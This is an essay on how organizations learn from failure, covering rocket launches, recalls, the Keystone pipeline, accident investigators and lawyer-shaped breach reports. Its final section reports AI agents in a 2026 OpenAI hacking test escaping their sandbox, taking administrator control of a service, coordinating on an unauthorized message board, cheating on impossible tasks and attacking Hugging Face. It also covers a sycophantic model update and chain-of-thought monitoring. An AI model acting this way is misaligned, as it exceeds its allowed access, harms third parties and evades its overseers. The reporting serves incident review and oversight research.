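Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn*, studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used a statistical model to estimate a launch's chance of failure from the organization's number of past successes and failures. Organizations with past failures were less likely to fail again, while past successes brought little improvement.

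According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, after a year organizations kept an estimated 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, about 70 percent of the lesson from a failure would remain after three years, and 4 percent of the lesson from a success.

They argue this happens because a failure forces an organization to look for causes. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little about it. The next year foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its seven crew members. Investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. Desai advised organizations to analyze small failures and near misses instead of waiting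 for a disaster (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

However, the study counted failures, not investigations. After losing a rocket, an organization may also change its design, hire better engineers or launch more cautiously, so an improvement wouldn't prove that the investigation helped.

### How random data can look like learning

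A more basic problem is that the usual statistical method can find learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed this using simulated sets of 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure. It applied the kind of model that Madsen and Desai had used, which includes running totals of past successes and failures. In one data set with six failures, the model indicated that each past failure cut the chance of another by 3 percentage points. Across many random data sets, the model produced a statistically significant result about half the time, when a sound test should do so about 5 percent of the time.

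This happens because of how the two totals grow. The attempts, taken in order, form groups that each end with a failure. Within a group, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes climbs. The failure comes last, when the number of successes is highest, so the model links more successes to a higher chance of failure. But the failure rate isn't rising over time, so the estimate for past failures has to be negative to compensate. The result looks just like what would appear if companies became complacent after success and wiser after failure. The running totals also drift in a way that makes the standard test of significance unreliable.

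Bennett and Snyder then applied the usual model to 41,704 liver transplants in the United States. Hospitals seemed to learn from patients who died within a day of the operation. But when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as strong.

They next compared each transplant with the ones just before it at the same hospital, using 111,619 operations. If a patient died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of 1.1 percent. Earlier deaths among the previous ten operations generally made no difference.

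This doesn't show that hospitals can't learn. They averaged about one transplant every nine days, so ten operations cover roughly three months, and a thorough investigation may take longer than that to change anything. Some of the deaths presumably weren't caused by mistakes.

Bennett and Snyder also wrote that their results don't necessarily refute the earlier studies, whose adjustments may have reduced the problem. Madsen and Desai, for example, gave older experience less weight, which should keep the totals from drifting as far. Strategy Science (2026), which published the critique, gave it a best paper award, and the awards committee wrote that the flaw had "shaped an entire literature's conclusions." Until someone settles the matter by rerunning the launch data with a sounder method, the launch study is weak evidence that failure teaches companies much.

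The industry's overall record is also inconclusive. Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* that more than 5 percent of orbital launches still fail and that the rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. But new companies and new rockets keep arriving, and GAO found that nearly a third of a new model's early launches fail, so the average could stay flat even if every company were improving.

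Apparent improvement at new companies can be misleading too. According to The Space Review, novice companies failed on 57 percent of their second launches and 33 percent of their third, a drop it attributed as much to companies not surviving their early failures as to learning.

Suppose 50 careful companies each have a 20 percent chance of failure per launch, and 50 careless ones have an 80 percent chance. None of them improves, and any company that fails twice closes. On the first launch, half the rockets fail. By the third launch, 48 careful companies remain but only 18 careless ones, and the failure rate has dropped to 36 percent even though no company has learned anything.

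The FAA could use its records to track individual companies over time, but its officials told GAO that the agency does not analyze mishap data in aggregate.

### Voluntary recalls and confessions

A company that investigates willingly may learn more than one acting under orders. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) compared car recalls that manufacturers started themselves with recalls the government forced on them. It found that carmakers learned more from the voluntary recalls, as measured by the fall in later forced recalls. Managers who choose a recall may be more committed to finding the cause, although an order may push a complacent company to take a problem seriously.

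This supports letting companies take the lead, but forced recalls can fall without carmakers building safer cars. Suppose a carmaker has ten serious defects a year, recalls six voluntarily and waits for the government to force the other four. If it acts sooner and recalls eight voluntarily, forced recalls drop by half, even though it still has ten defects a year. Drivers benefit from the earlier recalls, but the carmaker hasn't learned to build better cars.

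Counting all recalls would create another problem, because voluntary recalls depend partly on what managers decide to admit. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage affected companies' voluntary recalls for severe problems but not their involuntary recalls. A change in the number of voluntary recalls may therefore reflect news coverage more than the products themselves.

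Researchers don't agree on medical devices either. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of food companies, describes earlier findings on learning from recalls as mixed, including those from the device industry. A device maker may recall a product because the design was bad or because the factory didn't follow a good design. A company could get better at running its factory but not at design, and a single count of recalls wouldn't separate the two.

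For device makers, better reporting can also look like more failures. Suppose a company has 100 malfunctions a year and reports 50 of them. It then improves its product, which cuts malfunctions to 80, and its complaint handling, which raises the share it reports to 80 percent. The FDA now receives 64 reports, and the company appears to have gotten worse. BD's review of its old service records had a similar effect on its reporting figures.

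In 2011, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that reported their own environmental violations to the US government and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. But the managers who chose to disclose may already have been cleaning up, in which case disclosure didn't cause the improvement. The government also shifted enforcement away from these companies, and fewer inspections would find fewer violations, though this is less likely to explain the better environmental performance.

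The cause a company settles on may also matter. Park, Lehman and Ramanujam found weaker learning when a failure was blamed on human error. A possible reason is that the company disciplines or retrains one worker and leaves in place the conditions that made the mistake likely. If so, investigators' habit of over-blaming workers, which MacLean and others found in experiments, would also limit what companies learn. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organizations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but estimated that their organizations treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy.

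Companies may also learn less when they can't tell why they failed. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most evidence of learning from failure comes from settings where causes are fairly clear and failures are rare. They found that among companies that make apps for Google's store, more past failed experiments went with lower odds of current success. A good investigation might help by making the cause clearer, but the study didn't test that.

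### Keystone's repeated ruptures

The Keystone oil pipeline can be followed from investigation to repair to the next failure. PHMSA issued corrective action orders after spills in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2022, and outside firms did a root cause analysis each time. The pipeline ruptured again in 2025. The table draws on GAO's 2021 audit of Keystone, the 2023 analysis by Flamberg and colleagues and PHMSA's 2026 report.

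| Spill | Barrels | Cause, according to investigators | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016, South Dakota | 400 | A faulty weld between pipes of different thickness | The company inspected similar welds on that segment and found no more defects |
| November 2017, South Dakota | 6,592 | A crack, probably from a vehicle damaging the pipe during construction | The company searched that segment for cracks, dug up several suspect places and found no similar damage |
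| October 2019, North Dakota | 4,515 | A badly shaped seam weld, where a crack formed | The company began inspecting the whole system for cracks with a new tool |
| December 2022, Kansas | 12,937 | A flawed weld on a bend that construction had probably overstressed | PHMSA limited pressure across the pipeline, and the analysts advised checking similar bends |
| April 2025, North Dakota | About 3,500 | A misaligned seam weld, where a crack formed during shipping | PHMSA lowered the pressure limit on similar pipe |

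The gaps between these spills ranged from about 19 to 37 months, with no clear trend. Keystone's record up to 2020 was mixed. GAO found that its operator had fewer serious accidents per mile than the national average over the decade. But from 2016 to 2020 the operator spilled more oil than average for the amount it moved, and ranked 57th of 80 operators. Faulty pipe or welds caused three of Keystone's six serious accidents, compared with 12 percent of serious accidents nationally. Six accidents are too few to prove much, but they suggest that Keystone had a particular problem with how its pipe was made or laid.

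The 2019 and 2025 ruptures were especially alike. The same mill, Berg Steel Pipe, made both pipes in 2008. In both, the edges of the steel met up to about 15 degrees out of alignment, the weld beads were out of line, and the crack began among tiny corrosion pits at the inner edge of the seam.

RSI, which led the root cause analysis of the 2019 rupture, considered whether the crack began while the pipe was being shipped by train. It ruled this out because metallurgists did not find the marks that a crack leaves when it grows in open air. In 2025 Blade Energy Partners found such marks on the newly broken pipe, which supported its conclusion that the crack had formed during shipping.

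RSI's conclusion about the 2019 rupture is open to question. The pipe that broke that year had been through the equivalent of 291 full pressure cycles. The 2025 pipe had been through 530, which Blade considered too few to explain its rupture without an earlier crack. But the 2019 pipe also had steel edges at different heights, a defect that would have increased the stress on it. The two counts may also assume different pressures, and PHMSA did not say that RSI was wrong.

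The mistake, if it was one, may not have mattered much. RSI blamed the shape of the seam, poor manufacturing and earlier inspections that had missed cracks. The company responded sensibly by inspecting seams for cracks, but its 2020 inspections missed the crack that caused the 2025 rupture. The diagnosis was broadly correct, but nobody made sure that the remedy worked.

PHMSA named the spike test as a way to check. An operator fills a pipeline with water and briefly raises the pressure far above its normal limit, so that a dangerous crack bursts while there is no oil in the pipe. PHMSA suggested going to 103 to 105 percent of the pipe's specified minimum yield strength, the stress at which the steel starts to deform. On this pipe, that is about 1,850 to 1,890 pounds per square inch, roughly one and a half times the pressure at which it ruptured.

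PHMSA did not calculate whether the crack would have burst in a test in 2020, when it was shallower. If the crack had survived, the test could have given false reassurance. But any crack that did burst would have shown the company that its inspection tool was missing cracks.

The company missed a clearer warning between 2016 and 2022. The 2016 leak came from a weld joining pipes of different thickness, and the 2022 rupture began at the same kind of weld on another branch of the pipeline. In 2018 the company had inspected that branch with a tool configured to find certain weld defects, but the tool was less accurate in bends and unreliable for cracks less than a hundredth of an inch wide.

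In April 2023, Flamberg and colleagues wrote that the 2016 leak had shown that such welds could have shallow flaws. Yet the engineers who calculated whether the pipe could carry more oil didn't allow for flaws that the tool might have missed. Flamberg's team also listed "over-reliance" on the tool's results as a contributing factor. Two years later, a different tool's failure to find a crack contributed to the next rupture.

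Earlier analyses could therefore have led the company to the problem behind the 2025 rupture, but only if someone had drawn a general lesson from them. After each of the first two spills, the company searched the affected segment for the same defect and found none. The broader question was why inspections kept missing cracks and whether the company could rely on them. RSI's analyses of the 2019 and 2022 ruptures both contained part of the answer. However, the team that analyzed the 2022 rupture concentrated on welds around the pipe, and the 2025 crack was in the seam running along its length.

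This is easier to see after five spills than after two. PHMSA also approved the company's plans for restarting the pipeline and could have required a spike test in one of its orders. In its 2026 report, PHMSA criticizes the operators for not using the test but doesn't discuss its own decision not to require it. The agency's stake in the outcome may have limited what it was willing to ask.

The operator did seem to learn about corrosion. In October 2012 an inspection found four places where more than 60 percent of the metal was gone, including one where only 3 percent was left. The company traced this to a poorly designed corrosion protection system and electrical interference from neighboring pipelines, and finished its repairs in 2013. GAO found that corrosion caused none of Keystone's serious accidents through 2020, compared with 30 percent nationally, though a pipeline that young should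 have had less corrosion than average. But the company could measure whether its corrosion protection was working, and hidden cracks are harder to check for.

Nobody can tell how many other ruptures the investigations prevented, because Keystone can't be compared with an identical pipeline whose operator didn't investigate. The series shows only that four supervised investigations in a row did not prevent a fifth large spill.

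### Sharing lessons between companies

Companies can also learn from other companies' failures, sometimes through their regulator. In 2008, inspectors from PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, discovered that some mills had been selling pipe that was weaker than the rules allowed. The next year the agency told operators across the country how to look for it. Keystone's operator had to replace 32 lengths of pipe before it could run the line at higher pressure.

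Standards can spread lessons too. In October 2008 the American Petroleum Institute adopted a limit of 3 millimeters on how far a pipe's weld beads could be out of line. The pipe that ruptured in 2025 was out by 3.7 millimeters, but the mill had made it under the previous edition, which had no such limit. The pipe also failed to meet the tighter specifications the company had set for its order. The new standard protected later buyers but did not address pipe already in the ground. PHMSA's 2026 report does name the mill and the year, so other operators with pipe from the same source know to check it.

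Launch companies have no comparable system, and none of them joined the voluntary one that the FAA tried to create in 2010. FAA officials and people in the industry gave GAO four reasons for their reluctance:

- **Trade secrets.** Competitors might work out a company's design from its account of what went wrong.
- **Limited usefulness.** Rockets differ so much that one company's lesson may not apply to another's vehicle.
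- **Penalties and publicity.** A report could reveal a violation, drive away customers or upset investors. There are so few launch companies that outsiders could easily guess whose failure an anonymous report described.
- **National security.** Technical details of a failure might fall under the export rules for military technology.

The argument about usefulness is the least convincing. GAO found that some mishaps came mainly from management practices or human error, which are problems any company can have. Companies also told GAO that they would be more willing to share information about processes than about designs, which would ease some concerns about trade secrets and exports.

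The fear of penalties and publicity is harder to ease because hiding a company's name wouldn't help much in a small industry. Some people GAO interviewed suggested exempting certain shared information from public disclosure. That might encourage companies to contribute, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether anyone had acted on the information.

Competition may discourage sharing even without these risks. When a company loses a rocket and shares what it learned, its rivals can learn the same lesson without losing a rocket themselves. A voluntary system depends on companies giving away something valuable in the hope that others will do the same.

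The NTSB recommended a database of lessons in 2015, after the fatal SpaceShipTwo accident, and the FAA agreed. The recommendation was still open when GAO published its audit in December 2023. In May 2023, the FAA had asked an industry committee whether companies would now find such a system useful, and FAA officials said they would keep trying even if the answer was no. The Aerospace Corporation, whose records cover every launch since Sputnik in 1957, said it would consider contributing from them if it could protect companies' secrets. NASA was also open to contributing. An Air Force official said that law and policy would keep much of the department's safety data out.

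In the meantime, FAA staff pass on some lessons informally. Companies told GAO that inspectors share what they have seen elsewhere, without naming the company involved, when they visit or help with a license. This avoids most of the industry's objections, but a company hears about another's mistake only if its inspector knows about it and remembers it when it is relevant.

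## Interviews with investigators about what shapes their findings

After Keystone's first two spills, the operator looked for more of the same defect instead of asking why its inspections kept missing cracks. An investigation can stop there without anyone lying. Researchers have interviewed investigators and studied their reports to learn how they decide when to stop, what to recommend and what to write down. Most of these studies rely on investigators' accounts of their own work and can't show whether the findings were correct, but they help explain how bias can arise among people who believe they are being fair.

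### Why investigators prefer causes they can fix

Nuclear and chemical plants investigate many small problems because learning only from disasters would be too dangerous. *Organizational Learning Activities in High‐hazard Industries* (Carroll, 1998) examined the assumptions behind these investigations. *Learning From Organizational Experience* (Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka, 2002) reported that a typical nuclear plant may identify more than 2,000 problems a year, 90 percent of which it would once have ignored. Even the best plants struggled to find causes beyond faulty equipment, human error and inadequate procedures.

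In their view, investigators and managers seldom look for deeper causes because they have no ready-made way to fix them and no way to tell whether a fix has worked. Managers expected concrete solutions, such as more training, closer supervision or more detailed procedures. A manager who learns that workers ignored the ladder rules can retrain them and close the case, but there is no obvious solution or end date if the team reports that people at the plant take risks to impress one another.

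In one of their cases, for example, a supervisor at a nuclear plant sent three men to replace light bulbs in a machine shop. One of them climbed onto the roof of a shed inside the building to reach the lights. A panel gave way and he fell ten feet, breaking several bones. The investigators found that nobody had briefed the workers, planned the job or insisted on a safety harness. They also suspected a local culture of risk-taking, in which the injured man, who was new to the department, may have seen the job as a chance to prove himself.

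But the team said the cause was that the worker, "the employee in charge" and the supervisor had not followed the accident prevention manual, although it had also found that the supervisor put nobody in charge. It recommended a full-time safety officer, clearer instructions from managers, more detailed guidelines, a possible company program on working at heights, and counseling for those involved, but nothing that would have made the lights easier to reach.

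Carroll and colleagues still regard the investigation as progress, because it alerted people outside the work group to a risky habit. They chose their three cases to illustrate a theory of how organizations learn, so the cases can't show how often investigations end this way.

A larger study, *Problem Investigation in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, Hatakenaka and Rudolph, 2002), surveyed the members of 27 investigation teams at three nuclear plants and the managers who received their reports. Team members rated their reports more highly when they had found lessons for the whole plant and identified safeguards that had failed. Managers preferred reports with stronger corrective actions. A team that wants managers to like its report therefore has a reason to concentrate on corrective actions, though the ratings are only opinions and don't prove that managers demanded a single fixable cause.

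*What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2010) reports interviews with 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes," those with a practical remedy already available. Most of the many influences on the investigators looked more like organizational conditions that also contribute to accidents than like faulty reasoning. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, reports that they considered their staffing rather scarce and disagreed about how far human error dominates as a cause. Both studies rely on investigators' own accounts, so they may miss pressures that the investigators didn't notice or didn't want to discuss.

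It makes sense for investigators to recommend only what an organization can do, but it is a problem if they also leave out the causes they can't fix. A regulator that counted the causes in a hundred such reports would partly be counting which repairs were practical at the time. A cause too expensive for any one company to address, such as a design used throughout an industry, might never appear.

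Fixing the fixable causes may still do a lot of good. *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (2004) cites a speech in which Shirley Jackson, then chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attributed the nuclear industry's improvement in the 1990s partly to plants assessing their own events and correcting the causes. The speech is weak evidence of how much the investigations contributed, because she also credited better maintenance and more attention to risk, and she was describing her own agency's work as well as the industry's.

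Independent investigators also have to decide where to stop tracing causes. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) compares national accident boards and argues that this choice is arbitrary. It depends largely on the investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen, which they often absorb from their training and methods without noticing. Replacing a company's team with an independent one therefore removes the company's stake in the findings, but the new team still has to make this choice.

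### How harm affects hospital recommendations

Lea (2025), in *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, reviewed published studies of hospital investigations and found that the investigations' recommendations also tended to focus on individuals' behavior instead of weaknesses in the system. The studies had no agreed way to judge whether a recommendation was effective.

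Lea's thesis, which is not based on interviews, examined why investigators focus on individuals. People with and without expertise in patient safety were given descriptions of incidents that differed in how badly the patient was hurt. When the harm was greater, participants held staff more responsible, thought it more important to investigate and were more likely to choose punitive recommendations. They did not consider the incident more avoidable. Expertise reduced this outcome bias but did not eliminate it.

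The severity of the harm often depends on luck. A nurse who gives the wrong dose to a strong patient makes the same mistake as one who gives it to a frail patient, but these results suggest investigators would treat the second nurse more harshly. They might not investigate the first case at all. This could be one reason NASA did little after foam damaged a booster on a successful shuttle flight in 2002. The results are another reason to be careful with findings from disasters, because outside investigators also know how badly things turned out.

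Participants responded to written scenarios, so the experiment shows what they said they would recommend without a patient's family waiting for an answer or a colleague's job at risk. Lea concluded that research still doesn't adequately describe how hospital staff develop recommendations in everyday practice. Researchers would have to observe their meetings to find out.

### Mistakes that nobody thinks are worth reporting

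A study at a Dutch chemical plant shows how interviewing the wrong people can mislead. The plant's roughly 200 employees filed an average of two reports a day about near misses and other hazards, under a system that guaranteed they would not be punished. But researchers who read 50 of these reports found very few in which people described their own mistakes.

For *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (2004), Van der Schaaf and Kanse asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 mistakes they had made and corrected. They would have reported only three of these to the plant's system. On average, they thought the mistakes could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported.

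Some of the plant's managers and safety staff had expected fear or shame to be a major reason operators didn't report problems, but no operator mentioned either. The operators said that they had already fixed the problem, that it had left no damage, that there was nothing to learn, or that the reporting system wasn't meant for such events. Promising not to punish people would do little to increase reporting.

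The study covered one shift at one plant with an unusually open culture. An operator who was afraid might not have admitted it, though these operators had just told a researcher about 33 of their own mistakes. I think their explanation is probably right for this plant. It also complicates the theory that companies hear about problems when reporting is easy, because reporting was easy here and the operators still didn't do it.

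### How lawyers shape data breach investigations

Fear of consequences matters much more when a company expects to be sued. After a cyberattack, a company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires a technical firm to find out how the hackers got in, so the firm's immediate client is often the lawyer.

Companies do this partly to gain legal privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, including those between a lawyer and experts who help the lawyer advise a client. A related rule, work-product immunity, covers documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so people suing the company may still obtain computer logs.

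For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with people involved in responding to breaches, including 23 lawyers as well as technical investigators, insurers and regulators. They took notes instead of recording, because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary to check.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged the technical firm to write a final report, and about half normally told it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5 percent of cases, since "we would have to document all the screw ups." When lawyers did want a report, almost all helped draft it. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs." A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who objected to a report saying that a particular server was vulnerable.

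Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One explained that if a report listed nine improvements and the client made only three, a later breach through one of the other six would look like negligence. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. Technical investigators disagreed because listeners forget the advice or leave the company, and an IT manager who wants money for better security can't show the board an unwritten recommendation.

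These habits grew stronger after a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One. A hacker had stolen data on 100 million of its customers in 2019. The bank's lawyers directed the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant wrote a full report on how the defenses had failed and what to change. A court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the lawsuit. The court noted that Capital One had shared the report with technical and management staff and already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach.

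The features that made the report useful therefore counted against keeping it private. Many lawyers responded by limiting who could see the findings and by hiring firms that didn't know the client's systems. The legal protection is strongest when the people repairing the system can't read the analysis. The Circuit Rider, a legal journal, describes three cases in which courts protected the work of consultants hired to help the lawyers, and in all three the consultants had not shared that work with the company's own response team.

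Several lawyers said a new firm has one advantage, because the company that ran the client's security before the breach would be investigating its own failure. But some investigators said a new firm works more slowly because it has to learn the client's network during an emergency. Rocket investigations involve a similar choice between people who know the rocket and people who don't have to defend it.

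Selective reporting also distorts what outsiders can learn. Lawyers were more willing to request a report when the company's security had been good. Suppose hackers breach 100 companies, half of which had poor security, and lawyers request reports for 20 of the well-protected companies and 5 of the others. Even if every report were accurate, anyone who studied the 25 reports would conclude that a fifth of breached companies had poor security, when the true share was half. Insurers told the researchers that, in practice, they almost never received even the reports that existed.

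The interviews are good evidence of how lawyers justify their practices, partly because the lawyers were admitting something unflattering. They are weaker evidence of the practices' effects, because technical firms sell reports and further services and so have an interest in saying that written recommendations matter. Schwarcz and colleagues also acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common each practice is or what causes it. Nobody has yet compared the number of later breaches at companies that received full reports with the number at similar companies that didn't.

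These findings apply only partly to supervised self-investigation. PHMSA can order a pipeline operator to produce a written root cause analysis, so the operator's lawyers can't simply advise against having one, though they may still influence its contents. One lawyer in the study described preparing a separate document for regulators that required a report, instead of giving them the privileged one. Braithwaite similarly observed that drug companies keep different records for themselves and for outsiders.

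### Whether privilege makes people more candid

Lawyers reply that privilege allows people to speak freely. An engineer who suspects that a colleague left a server unprotected may not say so if the remark could appear in a lawsuit. Early theories are also often wrong. In one breach, a chief executive immediately assumed that hackers had entered through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the attack had begun earlier. A memo recording the first theory could have embarrassed the company and misled a jury.

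The effect seems more limited before a breach. Routine security assessments usually have little legal protection, but most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought companies did them anyway because the benefits outweighed the risk. Lawyers did tone down some assessments. The lack of protection therefore seems to affect what companies write more than whether they look for problems.

Privilege also protects employees less than the company, because it belongs to the company, which can later choose to give their statements to the government. An engineer talking to the company's lawyer can't rely on it for personal protection, even though the investigation needs the engineer to be candid.

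Safety investigations of air accidents protect witnesses differently. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules, the investigating authority may not release witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. The findings are still meant to be published. The United States protects witness statements less, and the NTSB often publishes interview transcripts, but US law bars the use of the board's conclusions about cause in lawsuits for damages.

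Both approaches limit the legal risk of speaking candidly without hiding the explanation of the accident. In breach investigations, privilege often hides the explanation, and the fear of losing privilege can prevent anyone from writing it down. Under the accident rules, a public body also decides what to release, while the company decides whether to claim privilege.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a system closer to the accident model. Companies would receive a new privilege covering their response to a breach, and sharing reports with insurers or regulators would not waive it. In return, companies would have to disclose standard technical evidence about what happened. However, a company could still decide what evidence to collect, and it could not disclose logs it had not kept. The researchers therefore suggest requiring automated collection, or having outside technology providers collect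 the evidence, so that it would exist regardless of what lawyers advised.

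## AI developers' own reviews and the first outside checks

After a data breach, a company's lawyers often decide how much anyone writes down. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had to explain how its own AI models had hacked another company. As is usual, outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, assisted OpenAI's lawyers. But OpenAI also published a 37-page report and let outsiders study some of the evidence and publish their own findings.

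AI developers' post-incident reviews receive much less supervision than a launch company's. OpenAI submitted its investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat to an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board. No regulator had to accept the investigation or the plans before research resumed.

### Two reviews from 2025

Earlier reviews mostly dealt with faulty products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy, and that some expert testers had thought the model's behavior seemed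 slightly off but the company launched the update anyway because users in trials liked it.

This review was better than some of the launch reports GAO read because it named a decision as well as a technical fault. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a comparable review that September, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company attributed a period of poor answers to three software bugs and acknowledged that its own tests had not detected the decline users were complaining about.

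Nobody outside either company could check these accounts. But customers had already noticed both failures, so the companies had little to gain from silence. A developer may have more to gain from staying silent about a failure during private testing, because outsiders may never learn that it happened.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. They switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability, and they run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no way out. In July 2026 OpenAI was running one such test, ExploitGym, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents, able to run programs and take other actions by themselves for many hours.

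Some of the agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

Other AI executives soon pressed OpenAI to release more, according to Fortune (2026). By July 29 Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI's full technical report followed on August 26. It is candid about the warnings that staff received before the attack:

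| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and saw agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
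| July 4–5 | Agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | They investigated, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

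The July 5 response was a small self-investigation, and it failed. Staff identified how the agents had gained control and blocked that route, but less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents got back onto the internet by a different one. Staff had addressed the immediate cause without asking why the agents kept trying to get out. Keystone's operator similarly addressed only the immediate causes of its first two spills.

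The published report doesn't fully explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue. It leaves unclear whether they lacked a rule, the authority to stop the run, or an understanding of what they were seeing. OpenAI wrote that it was concentrating on technical lessons and would continue to review separately how it responds to such incidents.

As with Antares and the Falcon 9 strut, the corrective actions cover more than the stated causes. OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI posted the same day, goes further than the technical report and acknowledges that weak escalation contributed to the incident. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the summary says "should."

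Another sign of a favorable slant is that the OpenAI technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario," the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That is a strange description of something that had been building up for weeks. OpenAI's own review of past training found that one kind of improper probing had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that the most serious unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior.

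OpenAI also reported that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system uses AI to read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought. The claim may be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same incident again is an easy test. A better test would use a kind of misbehavior that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

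Even so, OpenAI published several facts that a company trying to protect itself might have left out, including the missed warnings and the role of its own training. The report's slant is mostly in what it emphasizes. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI did not release the exact instructions it gave the agents and that its report was notably less technical than Hugging Face's.

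### The terms of the outside review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, published a separate outside review on the same day with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. For the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood employee worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

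Their agreement, reached on July 29, covered seven questions. METR would find out which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehavior.

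The seventh question was reasonable, although it could help OpenAI by shifting some blame to a test that other people had designed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

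OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It told METR that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the internal software service that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR could not check the first claim under its terms. The dates excluded the late-May sighting and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19.

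The limits on subject matter were probably more important. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. It also could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behavior had arisen in training. METR could therefore examine the agents' actions but not those of OpenAI's staff and managers. OpenAI had put off part of that subject in its own report, so no outsider has published an examination of why people missed the warnings.

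METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. It needed the models to analyze roughly 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The reviewers also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

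OpenAI had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's report. METR could describe the terms of its work and say whether redactions had affected its conclusions. It wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report points out. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private version, so METR paraphrased others.

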